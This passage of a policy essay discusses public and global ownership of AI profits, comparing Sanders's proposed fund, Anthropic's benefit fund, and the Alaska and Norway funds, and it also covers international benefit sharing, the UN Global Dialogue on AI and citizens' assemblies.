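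Under rules adopted in 2018, the state draws about 5% of the fund's average value a year, close to the rate in Sanders's bill, and divides it between dividends and public services. The 2025 dividend used only about a sixth of the draw, which suggests that when a government is short of money, a fund meant to pay for both cheques and services tends to pay mostly for services. Alaska has no state income tax, and legislators cut the dividend mainly to avoid introducing one.

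Norway puts its oil and gas income into a fund now worth around $2 trillion, and parliament spends part of it through the ordinary budget instead of paying citizens a dividend. Under a 2001 guideline, governments should spend no more over time than the fund's expected return after inflation. Governments first estimated that return at 4% a year and lowered the estimate to 3% in 2017. Parliament can exceed the guideline in a bad year, and voters can remove members who do so carelessly.

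If the 100 citizens followed Norway's rule, they would invest their $100 million and spend $3 million a year. Future citizens would then have a share, even though they can't vote. But saving enough for the $15 million language tools would take five years and leave nothing for clinics or retraining. A permanent fund is poorly suited to urgent needs, such as recording speakers already in their eighties. A fund worth trillions can meet more of these needs from its returns.

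Other governments commit the money to a specific purpose. Fortune (2026) reports that Texas and New Mexico have used their funds mainly for education. In 2022, about 70% of New Mexico's voters approved a larger annual withdrawal to pay for early childhood education and schools. In Alaska, by contrast, 83% of voters in 1999 opposed using some of the fund's earnings to pay for government.

These votes are a better guide than a poll about an imaginary fund, because the voters knew what they would gain or lose. Alaskans had been receiving cheques for 17 years, and many saw the proposal as a threat to their own money. New Mexicans had never received a dividend, so spending more on children took no cheque away from anyone. Because of this difference, the votes don't show that Alaskans care less about schools than New Mexicans do. The difference also suggests that the first use of a fund may be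 hard to change, which is a good reason to debate it before the first payment.

The table compares the funds on the five points.

| Fund | Source of the money | Owner | Who chooses its purposes | Who receives the money | Who can remove the deciders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | 5% of its shares if stockholders approve, and perhaps more | Anthropic | Undecided in late October 2026; the company's board by default | Undecided; perhaps non-profits or particular groups | The Trust and the founders, if the board decides |
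| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | The Foundation, a charity | The Foundation's directors | Mainly health and AI safety projects, with some community groups | The other directors, or a court |
| OpenAI's proposed public wealth fund | Not fixed | The public | Not fixed | Every citizen | Not fixed |
| Sanders's fund | Half the stock of large AI companies | The federal government | Congress for spending; the commission for votes in companies | US residents, through payments and services | Voters for Congress; the summary lists no rules for removing commissioners |
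| Alaska Permanent Fund | At least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties | The state | The legislature and governor | Eligible residents and public services | Voters |
| Norway's oil fund | The state's oil and gas income | The state | Parliament | The public, through services | Voters |

### Reasons for owning AI collectively

Alaska and Norway owned their oil before anyone pumped it, while AI companies built their models with private capital. Sanders argues for a public share on the grounds that those models depend on an enormous amount of human work. His summary quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that the models were trained on humanity's collective experience and knowledge.

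*Collective ownership of AI*, by the philosopher Markus Furendal (2024), examines this argument, which is easiest to apply to identifiable works. Early image generators often imitated Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy artist who had posted many pictures online with careful descriptions. A company could pay him for a licence, so treating him fairly doesn't require public ownership of the company.

Paying people for the traces they leave online is harder. One person's messages and clicks are worth almost nothing until a company combines them with those of millions of others. People also agreed to the relevant contracts before they had heard of training data. Programmers spent years answering one another's questions on the website Stack Overflow, which later sold AI developers access to the answers. When contributors complained, the company pointed to its terms of service. Furendal thinks the contributors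 could reasonably reply that nobody had told them what they were agreeing to.

A fund would have the advantage of not requiring anyone to price each person's contribution, but the argument doesn't show how large the public's share should be. Engineers, investors and chip makers contributed too, and the data gives no basis for deciding whether the public is owed 5% or 50%. The argument also doesn't justify paying only Americans, since people all over the world wrote the training data.

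Furendal finds the case for collective ownership most convincing when it rests on concerns about power. He accepts that private ownership gives a few companies large profits and a great deal of control, but he thinks regulation and taxes might be enough to address this. The case for collective ownership is stronger if AI could concentrate so much economic and political power that it threatens the institutions meant to protect justice and democracy. Citizens who rely on regulation can only react to what companies decide, and a sufficiently powerful company might be able to block regulation.

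That argument favours Sanders's fund over a cheque from Anthropic, because money alone would leave the companies' power unchanged. It also supports some options that need no fund. Furendal describes publicly funded research, worker-owned companies, public AI services at a fixed price, and prizes for particular inventions. The citizens could offer a $15 million prize for a medical translation tool in the minority language, provided anyone could use the winning tool for free. A company could recover its costs, and the public would decide what it worked on. This would help the fifteen more directly than owning shares in a company that had no interest in their language.

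### Political control and dependence on AI profits

The most serious objection to public ownership is that it gives politicians power over companies whose products answer people's questions about politics. A president who disliked what a chatbot told voters about him could pressure commissioners he had nominated. Sanders's commission has some protection, since Congress supplies the names and no party can hold more than four of the seven seats, but four seats are still a majority. In 2025, the Trump administration dismissed members of several independent commissions and argued that the president was free to do this. A fund's independence would therefore depend partly on what the courts allow.

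Supporters can reply that companies already influence government. Sanders told reporters that AI companies' ability to spend against their opponents in elections made it harder to talk to them. Furendal sees danger from both companies and the state, and warns that a small political elite could abuse "collective" ownership in a state that wasn't under democratic control. Public ownership is therefore most attractive when companies threaten a healthy democracy, but it is most dangerous when the government is the threat. A country that fears both has reason to limit the powers of its government as well as those of companies.

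One way to limit the government's power over companies is to give it shares without full control. Norway's fund owns stakes in thousands of companies but may not hold more than 10% of the voting shares in any of them. When the US government took about a tenth of the chip maker Intel in 2025, it agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters. Either arrangement would let the public share in AI's profits with less risk of political interference. But the commission could not then stop a company from releasing a dangerous product. Sanders wants the commission in large part for that power, so that the public has "the ability to stand up and say no".

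Ownership would also give the public a financial reason to protect AI companies. Suppose a new safety rule reduced the value of Sanders's fund by 10%, from $7 trillion to $6.3 trillion. The annual payment would fall from $350 billion to $315 billion, costing a family of four about $400 a year. The family might still support the rule if it prevented a disaster, but they would notice the smaller cheque every year and might never know that the rule had prevented one.

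Norway's fund, which has excluded companies on ethical grounds for two decades, offers a mild example of this pressure. In November 2025, parliament suspended new exclusions while it reviewed the rules, after the finance minister warned that the rules might force the fund to sell some of the largest American technology companies. Parliament may have been right to want a review, since those companies made up a large part of the fund, but the value of the shares was plainly one of its reasons.

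Officials who both collect money from an industry and police it face a similar conflict. One U.S. agency used to collect royalties from offshore oil drilling and also enforce safety rules on the rigs. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, the government divided this work among separate agencies. It could likewise separate the AI fund's managers from the officials who test models. This would reduce conflicts within the administration, but Congress would still both write the safety rules and spend the dividends.

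Taxes create some of this dependence too. A government that taxes company profits at 21% loses revenue when a safety rule reduces those profits, but governments still regulate profitable industries all the time. A fund that owned half of every large AI company would have much more to lose, and a yearly cheque would make the loss visible to every voter. Amodei's preferred taxes would bring in less when companies had high share prices but no profits, but Congress could raise or lower them without taking back anyone's shares.

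Letting the fund sell shares would be the simplest way to reduce the dependence. Each year it could exchange a tenth of its AI shares for shares in other industries and countries, much as Norway invested its oil income around the world. A safety rule that hurt AI companies would then reduce the payments less. Sanders's ban on selling prevents this, probably because a fund that sold its shares would also lose its votes. Selling would also cause the public to miss some of the gains if AI companies kept growing faster than the rest of the economy, and it might lower the price of the remaining shares. A fund that kept a small voting stake and invested the rest elsewhere would have less money at risk in AI companies and less power over them.

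## Deciding across national borders

Senator Sanders's fund would pay only US residents, and Norway spends its oil money on Norwegians. But people all over the world may lose work to AI. The 100 citizens may live in a country with no large AI company to tax. They would then get a share of AI's gains only if foreigners agreed to give them one, because there is no world parliament or electorate to require it.

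### Counting states or counting people

A body that claimed to speak for the world would need a rule for how much weight each country gets. India has about 1.46 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people, and Estonia has about 1.4 million.

| Rule | India | Estonia |
|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote, as in the UN General Assembly | 1 of 193 votes (0.5%) | 1 of 193 votes (0.5%) |
| One person, one vote | 18% of the votes | 0.02% of the votes |
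| A lottery for 1,000 seats among the world's population | About 178 members | A 16% chance of having any member |

A rule of one state, one vote gives an Estonian about a thousand times as much weight as an Indian. The 97 least populous UN members could outvote the other 96, although they contain less than 5% of the world's people. The rule also has each government cast its country's vote, so a minority that always loses at home has no say in international decisions either.

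One person, one vote would give the ten most populous countries more than half of the votes. It would help minorities whose language is spoken in several countries, because they could vote together across borders. But it would require free elections in countries that don't hold them.

Sortition gives countries roughly the same shares of seats as one person, one vote, without elections, but most small countries would have no members. Organisers could guarantee every UN member a seat and fill the rest in proportion to population. In an assembly of 500, India would then have about 56 members and Estonia one, so an Estonian would still have nearly 20 times as much representation as an Indian.

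Some international bodies give more votes to richer countries. At the International Monetary Fund, votes depend mainly on the size of a country's economy, and the United States has enough to block the most important decisions on its own. Countries that paid into a global AI fund might demand the same arrangement.

### Money, computing power and access to models

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) sets out what countries could share. The report comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation.

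Money is the most flexible option, because people can spend it on things that have nothing to do with AI. Companies could give away part of their profits, or governments could tax those profits and increase foreign aid. A public body could also buy shares in AI companies and pay the dividends to people abroad. But the record of foreign aid is discouraging. In 2023, only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN's target of 0.7% of national income.

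Countries could also share what developers need to build AI. Governments could pool computing power, as European countries pooled money for the particle physics laboratory CERN. Developers in poorer countries could then apply to use the shared computers. But computing power is little use without engineers, and in 2022 only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India had stayed there. Developers also need data and knowledge of training methods, which leading companies increasingly keep to themselves.

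The third option is access to finished systems, through subsidies, lower prices in poorer countries or models that anyone can download. In January 2025, a $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription would have cost at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. Free models remove that cost, but about a third of the world's people have no reliable internet connection.

These options help different people. Cash can go directly to the poorest households. Computing power helps developers first, and cheap access mostly helps people who already have a suitable phone and some technical skill. The fifteen would gain little from a cheaper model that handles their language badly, but they might be able to train a better one with shared computing power and a few engineers.

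### Why the holders might share, and what could go wrong

The countries and companies that hold these resources may share them out of concern for poorer people, but Dennis and colleagues also list several selfish reasons. Leading states could offer access to AI in return for following safety standards, much as the United States offered civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s under its Atoms for Peace programme. A country that expects a share of the winner's gains also has less reason to join a dangerous AI race. Some sharing protects the giver too. The United States gives other governments, including China's, data on satellite positions because everyone loses from a collision, and sharing tools for defending computer networks might bring a similar benefit. Finally, sharing can win allies and customers.

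Most of these are reasons to share AI's benefits with useful countries. A government that could build dangerous AI or controls part of the chip supply has something to trade. A poor country with few customers and no AI industry has much less to trade, although its people may need help the most.

Sharing could also be unnecessary, because software spreads easily, prices have fallen quickly, and most of the world can already download capable models. Dennis and colleagues take this possibility seriously but think deliberate sharing could still speed up the spread. Markets alone are also unlikely to help the fifteen.

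Other forms of sharing could do harm. Wider access to powerful models helps people who want to make weapons or spy on their neighbours, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Sharing technology could also intensify a race by bringing a trailing country close enough to think it might win.

Donors could also use AI to coerce recipients. If hospitals in the citizens' country came to rely on a donated foreign model, the donor could threaten to withdraw it unless the country voted with it on trade. Even sensible safety conditions may entrench inequality, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did by letting five countries keep nuclear weapons that the other members agreed not to have.

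### Who would choose among the options

By default, the states and companies that lead in AI would decide how its benefits are shared across borders. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that these states and companies have enough bargaining power to set the terms, but want the intended recipients to help design any scheme. They leave open whether states should get equal shares, whether shares should depend on population, and whether the least developed countries should get more.

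Those choices make an enormous difference. Suppose a global fund has $193 billion to give away:

- If every UN member gets $1 billion, that is about $714 for each Estonian and 68 cents for each Indian.
- If every person in the world gets the same amount, each receives about $24.
- If the money goes only to the roughly 700 million people in extreme poverty, each of them receives about $276.

Most states might prefer the first rule, but most people would do better under the second. There is a good moral case for the third, but it would give nothing to more than 90% of the world's people.

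The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which Dennis and colleagues mention as a possible inspiration, suggests a way to share the choice without a world electorate. Its board has 20 voting members, half representing donors and half representing developing countries, non-profits and people affected by the diseases. When the board can't reach consensus, a decision needs two thirds of the votes in each half. Donors therefore can't impose a plan, and recipients can't spend the money without the donors' agreement. This arrangement is well suited to money that donors can refuse to give. But it is a bargain between groups, and ordinary people who dislike the result can't vote anyone out.

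### Two days of talks in Geneva

Dennis and colleagues suggested that a planned UN forum could discuss these questions. The forum, called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 countries took part, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk! Earlier initiatives had been much more exclusive. Only the G7 countries had joined all seven of the major ones in a UN count, and 118 countries had joined none.

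The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) describes the Dialogue as a platform for discussion that meets for up to two days a year and doesn't cover military AI. The Dialogue could not allocate money, computing power or anything else. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. A separate panel of 40 scientists reports to the Dialogue each year but may not prescribe policies. In its first report, the panel warned that safeguards were not keeping up with AI's abilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026).

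A June 2025 draft from the United Nations (2025) would have given the process more force by providing for talks on a General Assembly resolution about AI governance. Negotiators removed that provision in July, according to CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The final text instead requires the co-chairs of the second Dialogue to consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. Even a resolution would not have been binding, since the General Assembly can normally only make recommendations.

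The speeches in Geneva showed how far apart governments were. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to rest on human rights law. The statement from the Group of 77 and China, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries, didn't mention human rights, and neither did Japan's or Türkiye's. A post on EJIL: Talk! found more common ground on universal access to AI and suggested that this theme could produce commitments. That is good news for benefit sharing, but a government can support universal access without saying who will pay for it or what people most need access to.

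In September, the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) found that governments and companies still had no consensus on AI's risks, the necessary safeguards or who should set them. The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

### What the Citizens' Track asked for

Most people in Geneva represented a government, a company or another organisation. The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to bring in people who don't. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and Ugandan Women in AI. The campaign calls for communities to hold local assemblies on AI, and for these assemblies and a global citizens' deliberation to become a central part of international AI governance. A local assembly could suit the fifteen better than a trip to Geneva, because they could hold it in their own language.

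The campaign launched a white paper in July and held events in Geneva. On 31 July, after the Dialogue had ended, it published recommendations for how the UN could support a citizens' track at the next Dialogue. In September, it was holding workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. These were all the campaign's own activities. The UN's terms open the Dialogue to "all relevant stakeholders", which leaves room for citizens, but they don't reserve seats for people chosen by lottery or require governments to answer an assembly's proposals. The campaign had gained a hearing and some allies, but it apparently had no formal role.

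### A global assembly as a trusted witness

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, made a more ambitious proposal in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). They want a global citizens' assembly to help slow the development of the most powerful AI. Its members would reflect the diversity of humanity, and it would be independent of AI companies and national governments.

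Landemore and Tang wrote in September, shortly after Dario Amodei had called for slower progress and Sam Altman and Elon Musk had agreed with him. They argue that the companies still can't simply slow down, because each fears its rivals and the American and Chinese governments fear each other. They compare the situation to a stag hunt, a story from Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each would rather share the stag than eat a hare alone, but a hunter who expects someone else to leave will chase the hare.

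Some invented payoffs show how this could work between two countries.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 4 each | US 0, China 3 |
| **US races** | US 3, China 0 | 2 each |

Suppose the US government thinks China will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 4*p* to the United States on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is better if *p* is more than two thirds. If the government puts the probability at 50%, it races, but if something raises its estimate to 80%, it holds back without being forced to.

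Landemore and Tang think this assurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which could provide the verification. But evaluators whom a company engages and who apply its definitions of danger can't reassure a rival government. An assembly that belonged to no company or country might be more believable.

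The argument depends heavily on the payoffs. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* for any possible *p*. Each side would race even if it were certain that the other would hold back, so a witness would change nothing. Landemore and Tang think a temporary lead isn't worth that much because it might ruin everyone, including the leader. President Trump seems to disagree. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in September he rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI, wins".

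It is also unclear why governments would trust the assembly. A lottery for 1,000 seats would select about 170 people from China and 40 from the United States. US officials might suspect that the Chinese members could not speak freely, and Chinese officials might suspect that the organisers shared Western values. The members would also depend on technical experts to tell them what was happening inside the companies.

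Citizens' assemblies might do better at work that requires judgement more than expertise. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could agree in advance on limits to what officials may do in an emergency, and review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately.

In an August essay for Noema, Landemore proposed a global constitution for AI as another source of influence. She compared it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which campaigners and governments cite against those who violate it. Countries that stayed out might also lose access to joint safety research or supplies of chips. The threat of losing chips could persuade a country that has to import them, but it would have little effect on the countries that control the supply.

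### Dividing the stag

Parts of the September proposal would carry over to sharing benefits. A global assembly could say which needs should come first, and its independence would matter just as much, because donors and companies favour their own projects. Its role as a witness may be even more useful here. Dennis and colleagues worry that rich countries will break their promises to share, after other countries have made plans that rely on them. An assembly could publish what each donor had promised and delivered, which takes much less technical knowledge than judging a secret model.

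The stag hunt is a poor model for sharing AI's benefits. Landemore and Tang's hunters all want the stag and need only the confidence to wait for it. Sharing benefits is more like dividing the meat afterwards, when a bigger portion for one hunter means a smaller one for another. Companies don't keep their profits out of fear that others will keep theirs, so an assurance that others will share would give them little reason to pay. Sharing is easier than the hunt in one way, because a country can fund vaccines or language tools without waiting for the rest, while a hunter can't catch part of a stag alone.

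Landemore's August essay is more relevant to benefits because it is about what AI should be for. She proposes that AI companies first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from the technology. People would then discuss the results with one another online. Finally, local and national assemblies would feed into a global assembly, which could ratify, change or replace the earlier drafts.

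The first stage would be fast, but it would miss the third of humanity without reliable internet, who have gained the least from AI so far. Landemore concedes that its results would have limited legitimacy and that chatbots tend to compress the world's moral diversity. Some chatbots give answers more secular or individualist than those of any society in a large international survey. She wants the UN to convene the final assembly so that companies don't end up owning it. But the UN is made up of governments, and the September proposal requires independence from them too.

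### Earlier attempts

Organisers have brought people from many countries together before, but the discussions have gone better than the efforts to influence policy. In September 2009, a project called World Wide Views gathered about 4,000 people in 38 countries to discuss climate change on the same day. About nine in ten thought it urgent to reach a deal at the UN conference in Copenhagen that December, but governments left the conference without a binding treaty.

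In 2021, a Global Assembly of 100 people met online around the time of the COP26 climate conference in Glasgow. The organisers drew locations by lottery, weighted by population, and local groups then found volunteers and helped them with internet access and interpretation. The members agreed on a declaration that called on governments to enforce the Paris Agreement. The assembly showed that people with very different incomes and languages can write a common text, but the negotiators in Glasgow had no duty to respond to it.

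Europe has gone further, with ten European Citizens' Panels involving about 2,000 randomly selected people in all, according to *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*. The first few contributed to a conference that ended in May 2022 with 49 proposals, including a call for fewer national vetoes. On the day it closed, 13 of the EU's 27 governments published a statement against rushing to change the treaties. A global assembly would probably have a harder time, since it would not have a union with its own parliament and courts behind it.

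A permanent global assembly has also taken longer than its supporters hoped. In early 2024, Landemore wrote that there were plans to launch one at a UN summit that September. *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) reports that it was still being set up in March 2025, with climate as its first subject.

Companies have found it easier to reach people. Meta's forum on virtual reality drew participants from 32 countries. In 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. But the companies chose the questions, and Anthropic heard only from its own users.

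### A small public or none

Critics of global assemblies can argue that humanity isn't a public. Citizens of one country share laws, news and parties, and those who lose a vote can expect to win another. The members of a global assembly would go home to people who had never heard of it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* describes small random assemblies as "lossy representations" of the public, a term from computing for copies that leave out detail. A global assembly of 1,000 members would leave out a great deal, since each member would represent 8.2 million people and a language with 800,000 speakers would have only about a 9% chance of having even one speaker present.

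This is a serious objection to letting such an assembly divide money by majority vote, since the losers would have little reason to accept the result. It is a weaker objection to an assembly that advises or monitors. The members of the 2021 Global Assembly did not belong to a common public either, but they could still tell negotiators what they had agreed on after hearing one another.

International meetings also favour people who can easily attend them. A company's lobbyist can get a visa and a week off work more easily than a farmer can, and is more likely to speak fluent English. The UN relies on voluntary donations to help participants from developing countries travel to the Dialogue. Choosing participants by lottery and providing funded places, interpreters and local hosts reduces this problem considerably, so unequal access is a stronger objection to stakeholder conferences than to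 assemblies.

The hardest objection to answer is that governments can ignore a global assembly. Governments can ignore their own voters too. Hendrix reports that in five national polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, yet the administration refused a slowdown. Those Americans can at least vote against the president's party, but a global assembly would not give people in Kenya or Bangladesh that power.

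Landemore replies that the present alternative is worse, because a few companies and "a couple of governments" are deciding for everyone else. That fairly describes who controls the most advanced AI, and it is a good answer to anyone who rejects global assemblies for being imperfectly representative. Citizens of other countries did not elect the US Congress or Anthropic's board. But if powerful states ignored a global assembly, the same companies and governments would remain in charge, and they could cite the assembly as evidence that they had consulted the world.

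Besides creating an assembly or keeping the present arrangement, poorer countries could bargain as a group, as the Group of 77 already does, or insist on half the votes in any fund that claims to act for them. The fund's board would have money to allocate, and its rules could require it to respond publicly to a global assembly's priorities before voting. The fifteen would probably have more influence through a board that had to reply to them than through a declaration in Geneva, though they would still need to persuade someone to finance the fund.
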